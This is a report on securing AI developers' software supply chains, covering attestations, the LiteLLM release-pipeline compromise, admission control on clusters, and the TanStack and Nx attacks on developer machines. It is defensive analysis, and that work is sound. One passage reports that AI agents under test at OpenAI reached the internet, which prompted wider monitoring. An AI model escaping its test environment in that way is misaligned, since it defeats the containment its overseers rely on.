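| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Makes later tampering detectable |
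| 3 | A service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Makes it much harder for one build to alter another or forge its record |

None of these levels requires anyone to review the source. SLSA has a separate set of levels for protecting repositories, so a company that asks a supplier for "SLSA Level 3" should say which set it means.

Few packages have attestations. Solarin and colleagues found them for 2.0 to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, and PyTorch's October release had none. Hassanshahi and colleagues checked 1,198 of the most-used Java packages and found SLSA provenance for two. They could trace only 16% of the packages to a visible release pipeline on GitHub, partly because GitHub deletes the records of public build runs after 90 days.

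An attestation can also lead a rebuilder to the wrong source. For freezegun 1.5.2, a Python testing package, the attestation named the commit that started the release workflow. The workflow then updated the version number in a later commit, so Macaron rebuilt the earlier code and got version 1.5.1. Macaron's developers have since fixed the error.

Packages with attestations are much easier to verify, but mostly not because of the attestations. On PyPI, AVP verified about 40 percentage points more of them than of other packages even when it ignored the attestations. Using the attestations added only 3.6 points. Projects that adopt attestations probably already have tidier releases, so adding attestations alone is unlikely to make a company's own packages rebuildable.

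### The LiteLLM compromise of 21 October 2026

After an attack in March, LiteLLM's developers introduced a new release pipeline. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes it as having isolated environments, stronger security gates and safer separation between releases. In October an attacker used LiteLLM's own pipeline to publish malware.

According to Wang, the trouble began on 27 May, when somebody put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. The developers quickly noticed, removed the file from the repository's history and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

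On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform. The agents there needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and somebody had given them an unrestricted one that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. GitHub doesn't require a second login factor when someone uses such a token, even for sensitive actions. The attacker took the token and ran workflows in internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

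LiteLLM kept its release workflow in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The attacker first tried to get a change approved there and failed, then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. The change made the workflow fetch its code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm".

A release normally needed approval from a special account that worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the developers had relaxed this rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start a release and the other to approve it. Wang notes that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, though that would have left more conspicuous records.

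The times below come from Wang and from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides protections and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | It publishes container images with the same version |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the runs |
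| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's developers become aware of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images |

The release was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and the images stayed up for over two and a half hours because the developers had to wake the people with access. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package, Martin reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). Downloads don't measure the number of victims, because one company's automated builds can download a package many times and security scanners download it too. By late October no organization had publicly confirmed a breach, but within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon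 logins could access.

The malware was in all seven wheels, for Linux, macOS and Windows. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes three added files. When Python started, the 12-byte `cook.pth` made it run `cook.py`, which stole SSH keys, cloud logins, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools and the model-provider keys in a LiteLLM server's database. `sitecustomize.py`, which Python also runs at startup, installed a backdoor that fetched new instructions every hour. As with version 1.82.8 in March, the malware could run even if a program didn't use LiteLLM.

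### Which checks might have caught it

The malicious files were never in the public repository, so reading it would not have revealed them. Checking the signature would not have helped either, because LiteLLM's pipeline "built, signed and published" the release, according to LiteLLM's incident reports. A cluster's admission control would also have let the software in if it accepted anything LiteLLM had signed. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key for container images with short-lived certificates. This protects against theft of the key, but an attacker who controls the official workflow can still get a signature.

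A provenance attestation would probably have passed too. It would have correctly named LiteLLM's own release repository and workflow, because the job ran there. It could have exposed the attack only if it also listed the code that the job fetched. SLSA has a field for such inputs but doesn't require a complete list, even at Build Level 3. If the code had been listed, a program comparing names exactly would have rejected "Berri-AI", but a person could easily have missed the hyphen.

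The attack also contradicts some common advice. In *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing library, explains that its maintainers hold no PyPI upload tokens and that only its GitHub workflow can publish. It concludes that an attacker can't publish a malicious package through a compromised developer account. This does remove a token that an attacker could steal, but in October a stolen developer account was enough to change a project's publishing workflow.

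The result of a rebuild would have depended on the source used. A rebuild from the lookalike repository would have reproduced the malware and could have matched the published package. A rebuild from the official tag, v1.107.0, would have differed, but that tag pointed to code labelled version 1.108.0. The published source archive matched a later official commit, apart from edits to five settings files. Four of those edits also appeared in genuine releases. A strict comparison would therefore have flagged genuine LiteLLM releases before the attack, and users might have learned to ignore the warnings.

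The automated rebuilders would probably not have got that far, because OSS Rebuild and Macaron didn't build compiled releases in Dietrich and White's study. LiteLLM 1.107.0 came as separate wheels for each operating system, made with maturin, a tool for packages that contain Rust code.

A simpler automated check would unpack the wheel, set aside the compiled parts, and confirm that every remaining file Python can run also exists in the project's official source. Here it would have found three that didn't. Mozilla.ai recommends a similar check, comparing the unpacked wheel with the tagged source. Comparing the wheel with the previous release, 1.106.2, would also have shown the new files, and this method works for packages whose source is hard to find. Neither method would catch malware inside a compiled file, so an attacker who expected these checks could hide it there.

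Building from source would have kept these files out, because the archive on PyPI omitted the folder that contained them. The only addition left in the archive was one line of settings, `data = "cook"`. A one-day release-age delay would also have kept the files out, since the first public report came less than half an hour after the upload. It makes sense for an AI developer to apply the delay and the file comparison to every package on the mirror, and save full rebuilds for the few packages that run next to model weights or signing keys.

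### Reproducible builds and repeatable training

Repeatable training means that running the same program twice on the same data gives the same model weights. It is a separate goal from reproducible builds, and a company can have either without the other.

Two training runs with the same PyTorch wheel can produce different weights because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 is rounded away. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Training involves an enormous number of such steps, so small differences can grow. The number of GPUs, the order of the data and the random starting values also affect the weights.

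PyTorch can run using only deterministic algorithms, but this often slows training, and its developers don't guarantee the same results across versions or kinds of hardware. A team that wants repeatable experiments therefore has to record the random seeds, data order and hardware along with the lockfile. Repeatable results don't mean the software is safe, because a credential stealer can run on every machine without changing the model's weights.

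A security team can have the training system hash and sign a model's weights when a run ends and record which code, data and environment produced them. The team can then check the signature before anyone loads the file. It usually can't check a finished model by training it again and comparing hashes, and for a large model that would cost too much anyway.

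## Controlling what runs on research and production clusters

Hashes, signatures and build records protect a cluster only if something checks them before a program starts, which is what admission control does. A container image bundles a program with the libraries it needs, so one image can bring hundreds of third-party packages onto thousands of machines at once. By default, Kubernetes doesn't check where an image came from. According to *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, a post on the engineering blog of the payments company Block, it downloads and runs whatever image a job names, even if somebody has swapped the image since it was built.

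### From submission to decision

Suppose a researcher wants to run a training program that uses fastgrid, the made-up package from earlier examples. On a cluster with full admission control, the job goes through these steps:

1. The researcher submits a job description. It names the image, the command to run, the settings, and the identity the job should have. An identity is an account for programs, and it determines which data and services the job can reach.
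2. The cluster confirms that the researcher may start jobs under that identity.
3. The admission controller looks up the image's hash. A name such as `trainer:latest` can point to a different image tomorrow, so the remaining steps use the hash.
4. The controller fetches the signed statements about that hash and verifies the signatures. One statement might come from the build service and give the source commit. Another might come from a scanner and list the packages inside.
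5. It compares the statements and the job's settings with the policy for that identity.
6. It starts the job, starts it and alerts somebody, or refuses it and gives the reason.

The comparison in step 5 might look like this:

```
Policy for "frontier-training"        This job
built by the company build service    yes
source merged after review            yes
settings merged after review          yes
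every package on the approved list    no (fastgrid 2.1.1)
decision                              refuse
```

Without the package list from step 4, the controller would have only the hash of a multi-gigabyte file and couldn't determine that the file contained fastgrid. The list covers only what the image contained when the scanner examined it, so the controller doesn't check any code the program adds by running `pip install` after it starts.

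Shopify produces image signatures with a service called Voucher, which every build pipeline calls automatically after it builds an image. Voucher examines the image, signs it according to the checks it passes, and stores the signature where the cluster can find it. Because Voucher does the signing, other teams don't have to manage signing keys. For outside software, the cluster should require the company's own signature as well as the supplier's, since LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious release of October 2026.

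A company also has to decide whether jobs can start when the controller itself is down. If they can, an attacker could bypass the controller by crashing it, but if they can't, one fault can stop all new work on the cluster.

### Google's production model

Google runs its services on Borg, its internal counterpart to Kubernetes, which starts more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Binary Authorization for Borg, which Google first described publicly in December 2019 (Google, 2019), checks jobs at submission. Google designed it mainly to guard against insiders and anyone using an employee's stolen login. Without the check, such a person could run their own program under the identity of, say, an email service and read users' messages.

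Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, sets out three default requirements:

- The code must be auditable. A signed build record links the image to its human-readable source, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code must come from a specified place in Google's source repository. This generally means that at least one engineer besides the author has approved it.
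- The job's configuration must go through the same review. Otherwise an engineer could take an approved program and change its command-line settings to make it copy data somewhere new.

Borg's central controller applies these rules before it gives a job the certificate that proves the job's identity to other services. A job that fails the check doesn't start, even if the person submitting it has permission to run that service. Each service's owners write its policy, and changing the policy also requires review.

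At least once a day, a second process checks running jobs and notifies the service's owners of any that no longer meet an updated policy or that somebody started in an emergency. This works better for policy changes than for attacks. If a package in a running job turns out to be a credential stealer, a notice the next day comes too late, so the security team needs to be able to find and stop every affected job immediately.

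In an emergency, Google's engineers can override the check with a flag and a written justification. The system logs the job with a snapshot of its code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the identity. The override also lets engineers start jobs if the authorization system fails.

The model has exceptions that are important for AI research. Every Borg service needs a policy, but the policy for a service without access to sensitive data may require only that code be auditable, or may turn the check off. Google also says that iterative machine-learning development doesn't lend itself to human review before every deployment. It uses "alternative controls" there but doesn't describe them, which leaves the least documentation for the part of the system most relevant to an AI developer.

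The requirements barely address the quality of outside code. Google Cloud acknowledges that Google often doesn't have the same review controls for every change that external developers make. A Google program containing the backdoored xz library could have met all three requirements if an engineer had imported the library through the normal process.

Google first introduced the check in dry-run mode, which logs violations but lets jobs start. Lees and Chuvakin recall that this exposed problems safely but left the operations team spending more time fixing violations than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically enforces the rules from the start, after a brief trial to check that they are correct. It also writes policies for whole parts of the organization, so each new project starts with one.

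Google had an advantage because most of its teams already used one source repository, one build system and one way of deploying software. An AI developer that rents clusters from several cloud companies and lets researchers choose their tools would have to connect each cluster and tool to the check separately.

### Anthropic's Dependent system

Anthropic built a system for this kind of mixed environment and described it in April 2025 at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. The abstract from BSidesSF (2025) is two sentences long and spells the system's name "Dependant". The longer account, a machine-written summary of Edher and Norman (2025), *Scalably Securing Third-party Dependencies in Large Codebases*, spells it "Dependent". The argument below and the claim that the system is used on training and inference clusters come from this summary, so the details warrant some caution.

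Edher and Norman argued that supply-chain attacks have become the most effective way into well-defended companies because other ways have become harder. The summary includes a comparison to buying "the wall factory", presumably meaning that an attacker who can't get over a wall can take over the supplier that builds walls for everyone.

They also argued that provenance standards such as SLSA don't solve this problem, because these standards establish where software came from but not what it does. Their example was the xz backdoor. A perfect provenance record for that release would have named the real project and one of its maintainers, who was the attacker.

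They also considered SLSA inadequate for mixed research infrastructure. The summary doesn't give their full reasoning, but few packages on public registries have attestations, which supports their view. If a cluster required an attestation for every package, researchers would need exceptions for nearly all of them.

Anthropic had been more enthusiastic two years earlier in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), where it called SLSA and a US government framework for secure software development the "gold-standard" and considered them largely transferable to AI models. The two positions are compatible because the 2023 post was mainly about tracing a finished model back to the company that made it. A company can prove the origin of everything it builds and still need another way to judge the packages it downloads.

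According to the abstract, Dependent enforces Anthropic's rules "at the network level" and lets engineers keep the tools and dependencies they need. This suggests a check on package downloads, which would make it closer to a curated mirror than to Google's check on finished programs. The two approaches have different gaps:

| Situation | Check when a job starts | Check when a machine downloads a package |
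|---|---|---|
| A job installs a package after it starts | Misses it | Sees the download |
| An image already contains a bad package | Can find it, if the image has a package list | Misses it, unless the image's builder used the same check |
| A researcher uses an unusual installer or scheduler | Needs a connection to each scheduler | Works if all downloads have to pass through it |
| The company's own code hasn't had a review | Can refuse the job | Has no effect |

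Network enforcement is the better starting point for research because it doesn't require everyone to build and launch programs the same way. It affects researchers only when they want a package the company hasn't approved, and Anthropic's automated scoring approves most of those without human review. But network enforcement doesn't protect a training run from unreviewed internal code, so a company with valuable models needs both checks.

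The summary comes with an AI-written review that describes the system as immature but its reasoning as sound. The review is weak evidence even about the system as it was in early 2025, and Anthropic has had well over a year since then to improve it.

### Anthropic's security report and stated aims

A month after the talk, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, partly to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as part of a set of more than 100 new controls. Several concern the integrity of software:

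| Measure | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Code changes | Signed commits, extra reviews for some changes and designated owners for critical code, in repositories that hold model weights or security infrastructure |
| Outside packages | Dependency scanning and package verification |
| Builds | A secure build pipeline that verifies signatures, using SLSA |
| Employees' devices | A list of approved programs, which blocks less sophisticated malware |
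| Outgoing traffic | Early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights |

The report doesn't explain how package verification works, or whether a cluster refuses a job that lacks the right signatures. The list of approved programs applies to employees' devices, so it isn't evidence of admission control on clusters.

The traffic limit is useful if a malicious package passes every earlier check. If the limit were 10 MB per second, copying out 1 TB of model weights would take about 28 hours, which would give a security team time to notice. Copying out an SSH key would take a fraction of a second, so the limit protects weights much better than credentials.

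Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, ordinary insiders and broad state-sponsored attacks, but not against state programs that specifically target the company. Google attributed the Axios compromise to a North Korean group, but the attack still falls within that scope because it hit anyone who installed the package. If a state planted a backdoor in a small library because Anthropic uses it, that attack would fall outside the scope.

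Anthropic's hiring material describes a more complete system. A guide for candidates to the company's security team lists provenance tracking, binary authorization and signed files among its developer security group's responsibilities. The stated goal is for verified builds to run on infrastructure that can prove its own state, with every deployment "logged and inventoried". In a job advertisement, Anthropic also seeks someone to strengthen build pipelines with isolated environments, signed attestations and automatic policy enforcement. Neither document gives the share of training jobs that must already pass these controls.

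Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive, central records of all critical AI development activities, and 1 July 2027 for a broad set of security improvements. Central records would help admission control because calculating the share of jobs that passed a check requires a list of all jobs.

OpenAI has published less on this subject. Its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* mentions admission controller policies on the company's Kubernetes research clusters, along with access rules that limit what each workload can do.

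### Three tiers of research code

In this made-up example, a researcher writes `dedupe.py`, a script that uses fastgrid to find near-duplicate documents in public web text. It works well, and other teams start using it in a shared library. Six months later, the company wants to use it to prepare data for its next frontier model. The code has barely changed, but a malicious version of fastgrid could do far more damage now than when the researcher first wrote the script.

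| Control | One-off experiment | Shared research library | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the job can reach | Public data and its own output folder | Internal datasets | Frontier weights and training data |
| Outside packages | Anything on the mirror that is at least a day old | Reviewed packages, locked by hash, at least three days old | The same, at least seven days old, and compiled from vendored source where possible |
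| Review of the company's own code | None | One colleague | A code owner and a second reviewer, who also check the settings |
| Build | The researcher's own image | The company's build service | A hermetic build with a signed record |
| Check when the job starts | Record the image's hash and confirm the job's identity | Refuse images that the build service didn't sign | Refuse any job that misses a requirement |
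| Installing packages during the job | Through the mirror | Through the mirror, with an alert | Blocked |
| Override | Rarely needed | One manager, with a log entry | Two people, with a log entry and an expiry time |

To move `dedupe.py` into the shared library, the researcher submits its source code for review, adds tests and names two owners. fastgrid gets the company's normal package review, and if the company allows only one version of each package, it has to match the version other teams use. The build service then makes a new image from the approved source. Nobody should promote the researcher's old image, because it may contain packages left over from weeks of experiments.

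Promotion to the frontier run starts from one exact commit of the library. The owners review every change since the last version the training team used, including updates to fastgrid. The build service rebuilds the library hermetically, and the training team tries it on a small job that has no access to real weights. Two people then approve the image's hash and the run's settings, and the policy for the frontier identity accepts only that combination. A later fix goes through the same steps, though the reviewers can usually read just the difference.

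Code can get into the frontier run without any of this. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* gives two ordinary causes: a developer who deploys a test program by accident, and someone in a hurry who bypasses testing. On a research cluster, code can also skip the step in less obvious ways:

- **A script in a shared folder.** The approved image starts normally, but its command tells Python to run `dedupe.py` from the researcher's folder. The controller checked the image, not the script. Reviewing the command helps, and the frontier job shouldn't be able to read code from folders that individuals can edit.
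- **A file that contains code.** An experiment saves a model checkpoint, and the frontier run loads it. Python's common pickle format can run code when a program opens the file. The company should convert such files to a format that holds only data.
- **A change after the start.** An engineer opens a command line inside a running job and edits a file to fix a crash. The controller has already made its decision, so the cluster should block this access or treat it as an override.
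- **Data that moves down.** Somebody copies frontier weights to the experiment area for a quick test. No code has moved, but every loosely controlled job there can now read the weights.

The last case is the reason to base a job's tier on what it can reach, not on a label its author chooses. Google ties each policy to a job's identity, so different rules can apply to the same program in different places, and a service's owners can restrict data to jobs that meet particular requirements. In the example, the storage system would release frontier weights only to the frontier identity. If a researcher labelled a job as an experiment, it would run under the loose rules but couldn't get the weights.

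### Uniform strictness or tiers

If the same rules apply to every job, nobody has to sort jobs into tiers and risk making a mistake, and code that becomes important later has already been reviewed. An attacker also can't start in a weakly protected tier and move up to a stricter one, which may be easy when tiers share machines. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes clusters that served both large models such as GPT-3 and rapid small experiments, so that researchers could scale up without changing their code. This is useful for research, but it makes the boundary between an experiment and a major training run hard to enforce.

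Companies can also misjudge where the risk is, as OpenAI's experience shows. Before July 2026, when AI agents it was testing reached the internet, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models on the research and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It then extended this monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models above a certain capability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

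The main argument against applying the same strict rules to every job is the time reviews would take. If 200 researchers each start ten jobs a day with changed code, and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews would take 333 hours a day, or the full working time of about 42 people. Reviewers under that load would approve most changes without reading them, including changes to the frontier run.

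OpenAI's experience also gives an idea of the expense and delay that strict controls cause when a company introduces them quickly. After the July incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload before letting it resume. Even after an incident this serious, OpenAI chose tiered safeguards. By 18 August it required the strictest tier for work with Astra, its most capable upcoming model at the time, and for all other cyber-related work. Many Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Most of the work went into isolating programs and networks, so admission control alone should cause much less expense and delay.

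Anthropic has been testing isolated networks, which are at the strict end of the range. In May 2026 it doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years, according to its *Previous goals*. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it published no figures. It now plans to move inference systems into isolated environments soon. Inference is a sensible place to start because the software that serves a finished model changes less often than research code.

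Review and build rules take people's time, so it is better to set them by tier. Some controls take researchers almost no effort and should apply to every job: a verified identity, a record of the image's hash, downloads only through the mirror, and at least a one-day delay on new packages. With these, a security team can find every job that ran a bad release, even in the loosest tier. The frontier tier should also have its own credentials and, where possible, its own machines, so that an attacker who takes over an experiment gains little.

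### Measures an assessor can ask for

Coverage is the first number to request, and the answer depends heavily on how the company counts. In this invented week, the frontier team has a temporary exception to meet a deadline:

| Kind of job | Jobs | GPU-hours | Check at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 9,000 | 200,000 | Enforced |
| Shared-library jobs | 950 | 300,000 | Enforced |
| Frontier training | 50 | 1,500,000 | Exempt |

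The company could truthfully report that it enforces its policy on 99.5% of jobs, although those jobs use only 25% of its GPU time and none can access the frontier weights. An assessor should therefore ask what share of the jobs with access to weights or user data had to pass a check that could have refused them. Jobs whose policy is in dry-run mode or accepts everything don't count. To test the answer, the assessor can submit a harmless unsigned image under each important identity and see whether it starts.

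The useful facts about overrides are how many there were, who approved them and how long the unreviewed software kept running. A log like Google's also records the reasons, and a sample of them is worth reading. If the same reason appears every week, the company should probably change the rule or fix the build process. A company with no overrides may plan well, but its engineers may also have found a way around the check. Long-term exceptions should be counted separately, because one exception can cover thousands of jobs. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" and resolving them on time among its next steps, but the report gives no numbers for either.

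The assessor should measure approval time from the researcher's request to the moment a job can use the package. Averages hide long waits. If a program approves 95% of requests in a minute and the other 5% wait two days for a person, the median is one minute and the average is about two and a half hours. But a researcher who needs 29 new packages to try vLLM, as in the earlier example, has a 77% chance of waiting two days for at least one of them, if the delays are independent. The assessor should ask how long the slowest tenth of requests take and how long a researcher waits before a whole project can run. It also helps to ask how many researchers withdrew a request, and to check whether the package turned up on the cluster anyway.

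## Researchers' workstations, notebooks and coding agents

Admission control checks jobs before they run on the cluster, but researchers have usually already tried the same packages on a laptop or in a notebook, hours or weeks earlier. A malicious package can steal credentials during that first run.

### Installing without leaving a record

A notebook consists of cells of code and one Python process, the kernel, which runs the cells in any order and keeps their results in memory. Suppose a researcher has had a notebook open since the morning, with a large dataset loaded, and now needs fastgrid, the made-up package from earlier examples. The researcher types this into a new cell:

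```
%pip install fastgrid
import fastgrid
```

The rest of the day might go like this:

1. pip looks for fastgrid in whichever index the machine's settings name and installs the newest version it finds, along with gridparse, which fastgrid needs.
2. The import loads both packages into the kernel, which runs under the researcher's own account. Their code can now read SSH keys, cloud logins, tokens in environment variables and the dataset in memory.
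3. The project's lockfile doesn't change. The notebook contains a request for fastgrid with no version, and the researcher may delete that cell once the install has worked.
4. An hour later the researcher installs another package, which needs an older gridparse. pip replaces gridparse on disk, but the kernel keeps using the version it has already loaded. A list of installed packages saved now would name a version that didn't produce the day's results.
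5. Somebody discovers that fastgrid is malicious, and the researcher uninstalls it. This deletes the files, but any code already running continues until the researcher restarts the kernel. The package may also have left a start-up file that runs with every new Python process.

Lockfiles, vendoring, review and hermetic builds apply to committed code, and this researcher hasn't committed any. Only the mirror can help, through its release-age delay and download log, and only if pip uses it. Three other common installs have similar gaps.

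| Way in | What determines the version | Where a security team could look it up later | When the code first runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook cell | The newest release that day | The mirror's log, if pip used the mirror | At import, or during installation from a source archive |
| Cloned research repository | That repository's own files | The researcher's copy, if it still exists | Often during installation |
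| Editor extension | The marketplace, through automatic updates | The editor's list of extensions | When the editor activates it |
| Globally installed tool | The last install or update command | The machine's global package folder | During installation or at the next use |

A cloned repository comes with its own dependency list and build script, and sometimes installer settings that override the company's. For example, a Python requirements file can name a different package index. Editor extensions come from separate marketplaces, so a mirror of PyPI and npm does not cover them.

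No project's lockfile covers a globally installed tool. npm also ignores a project's settings file during a global install, including any delay set there. In April 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line password manager, which has about 250,000 npm downloads a month. The malicious version was available for about an hour and a half. According to UW SSEC's *Security in the Age of AI* (2026), a talk for people who write research software, it stole cloud, GitHub and npm logins, SSH keys and the settings that connect AI tools to other services.

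### OpenAI and the TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. Publishing them took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attackers had poisoned a build cache in GitHub Actions and taken a token from a running job, so the malware came out of TanStack's own release pipeline.

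The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, describes unauthorized access to a limited number of internal source code repositories that the two employees could use. The attackers took "limited credential material" from those repositories. OpenAI said the attackers took no other information or code, and that it found no evidence of misuse of the credentials or of access to customer data or production systems.

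OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended user sessions and replaced all credentials in the affected repositories. It also restricted code deployment for a time and hired an outside forensics firm.

The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its iOS, macOS, Windows and Android applications. OpenAI didn't say that the attackers had copied them, and called replacing them a precaution. It re-signed its applications, reviewed past notarizations and arranged for platform providers to block new notarizations under the old certificate. Mac users had until 12 June to update, five weeks after the deadline that followed the Axios incident.

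OpenAI didn't explain why signing certificates were in repositories that ordinary employee devices could read. If a separate signing service holds the keys and accepts only finished builds, a stolen laptop login isn't enough to copy the keys.

After the malicious Axios release, OpenAI had sped up work on several controls, including a minimum release age for packages and software that checks where new packages come from. It was introducing them in phases, and the two devices hadn't yet received the settings when the TanStack attack came, 41 days after the Axios release. OpenAI said the settings "would have prevented the download".

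The release-age delay was probably the setting that mattered. Hsu points out in *Postmortem*, an account of a related attack on the build-tool company Nx, that the malicious TanStack versions had valid npm provenance. They would therefore have passed a check of their origin.

### Why a partial rollout protects so little

An attacker needs only one unprotected device. Suppose 90% of a company's devices have the delay, and 20 random employees install an affected package during an attack. The probability that all 20 devices are protected is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so the company has an 88% chance of at least one infection. At 99% coverage the chance is still 18%.

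Phased rollouts are reasonable, since a new setting can break installs for hundreds of people at once, but employees who can read signing keys, model weights or deployment credentials should come first, even if their setups are the most awkward. The company can also require the setting before a device may open sensitive repositories, so that a device that misses the rollout loses access instead of putting those repositories at risk. If machines already use an internal mirror, adding a delay there covers them all on the same day.

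The same attack spread to customers of the French AI developer Mistral. Mistral (2026) traced it to a developer's device and reported that compromised versions of its software development kits appeared on npm and PyPI and stayed up for roughly three hours on each. Mistral found no effect on its global infrastructure.

Nx's experience shows that a delay on installing new packages has no effect if the package manager is too old to support it. On the evening of the attack, an Nx contributor ran `pnpm install` in another organization's repository. That repository set a seven-day delay, which should have blocked the malicious package, then 77 minutes old. But the project also pinned pnpm to version 10.14, which predates the delay feature and silently ignored the setting. According to Hsu's timeline, the attacker was pushing code with the contributor's GitHub token fifty seconds after the install.

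A week later the attacker used the contributor's account to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the editor VS Code. It stayed in Microsoft's marketplace for about 17 minutes and in Open VSX, an alternative marketplace, for 36. Microsoft counted 28 installs, but Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations, and the two companies were still trying to explain the difference in late May. A maintainer noticed the release only because of a routine email from the marketplace.

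The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) confirms that the extension ran on a GitHub employee's device. The attackers claimed to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories, and GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) called that number consistent with its findings so far. GitHub replaced the key that signs its self-hosted server product, and customers had to install the new public key before they could update. According to StepSecurity, the extension also searched for the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

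Nx already had defenses that could have stopped this attack, but not where it happened. Nx required a second person to approve releases from its main repositories, but not from Nx Console. Employees were supposed to keep GitHub tokens in a password manager, but nobody checked whether they did. Because the contributor was working in an outside repository, the settings in Nx's own repositories had no effect. Researchers at AI developers routinely clone outside repositories, so protections are needed on the machine or the network as well as in company projects.

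### What notebooks record

After an attack like this, a security team needs to know which version of a package each machine had. Studies of public notebooks suggest that notebooks often don't record this. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites earlier work in which over 90% of published notebooks didn't document their external dependencies. Documentation was much more common in a sample tied to biomedical papers, where 15,817 of 22,578 Python notebooks (70%) had a standard dependency file.

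Having such a file didn't help much. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) tried to run those notebooks automatically.

| Stage | Notebooks | Share of all Python notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Python notebooks found | 22,578 | 100% |
| Dependencies declared | 15,817 | 70% |
| All declared dependencies installed | 10,388 | 46% |
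| Ran without errors | 1,203 | 5% |
| Gave identical results | 879 | 4% |

These figures are now dated, as are those from an older study of over 800,000 general notebooks, in which 24% ran and 4% gave the same results. Newer results are not much better. Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, collected code from papers that *Nature* published in 2024 and spent up to an hour fixing problems in each of 19 notebooks. Two reproduced fully and two were unclear. Eleven of the other 15 lacked data files, and four failed because of imports or incompatible packages. Missing versions are therefore only part of the problem, though 19 notebooks are too few for a precise estimate.

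The most relevant evidence for AI developers comes from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Jin, Wang and Nie (2026), in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, reran 12,106 notebooks that had all once worked there. With current packages, 26% still reproduced their original scores. When the researchers instead inferred each notebook's dependencies from its code and installed versions from the time of its submission, only 12% did, so guessing old versions from dates is evidently a poor substitute for recording them. Kaggle's system images would have been a better guide, but those more than two years old were no longer available.

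A notebook that doesn't run may still be repairable. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) examined 42,546 popular notebooks, of which 34,659 didn't run, but judged only 21.3% to be beyond repair. Jin and colleagues had an AI agent update 8,210 broken notebooks to work with current packages, and it restored the scores of 40 to 45% of them, at about $0.65 each. In a sample that people inspected, 71.5% of the better model's repairs did the same thing as the original code. Such repairs are imperfect, but they give a company an alternative to keeping old, vulnerable packages available for old notebooks.

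These notebooks were all public, and an AI developer's internal ones may be better or worse. A company can find out by picking 50 recent notebooks and trying to identify the exact packages each one used.

### What the remedies cost researchers

**Managed package settings** are the easiest remedy. The company's device-management software configures pip, uv, npm and the other installers on every machine to use the mirror and apply a delay. Most researchers will notice only that they can't install a package released that morning. The company also has to control installer versions, as Nx's old copy of pnpm shows. Hsu recommends a check that fails the build if pnpm is too old. On a workstation, the equivalent is a scheduled test that tries to install a harmless package published an hour ago and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Users and cloned repositories can still override the settings, so the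 company also has to block direct access to public registries at the network level.

**Remote development machines** make that block practical. Researchers use their laptops only to connect to a virtual machine in the company's network, where the company can control all outgoing traffic. Clinton writes that Anthropic's move to coding on such machines was "relatively painless" and gave the company more control and visibility than laptops alone. Traffic from AI agents on these machines goes through an egress allowlist, so stolen data can reach only a few monitored services.

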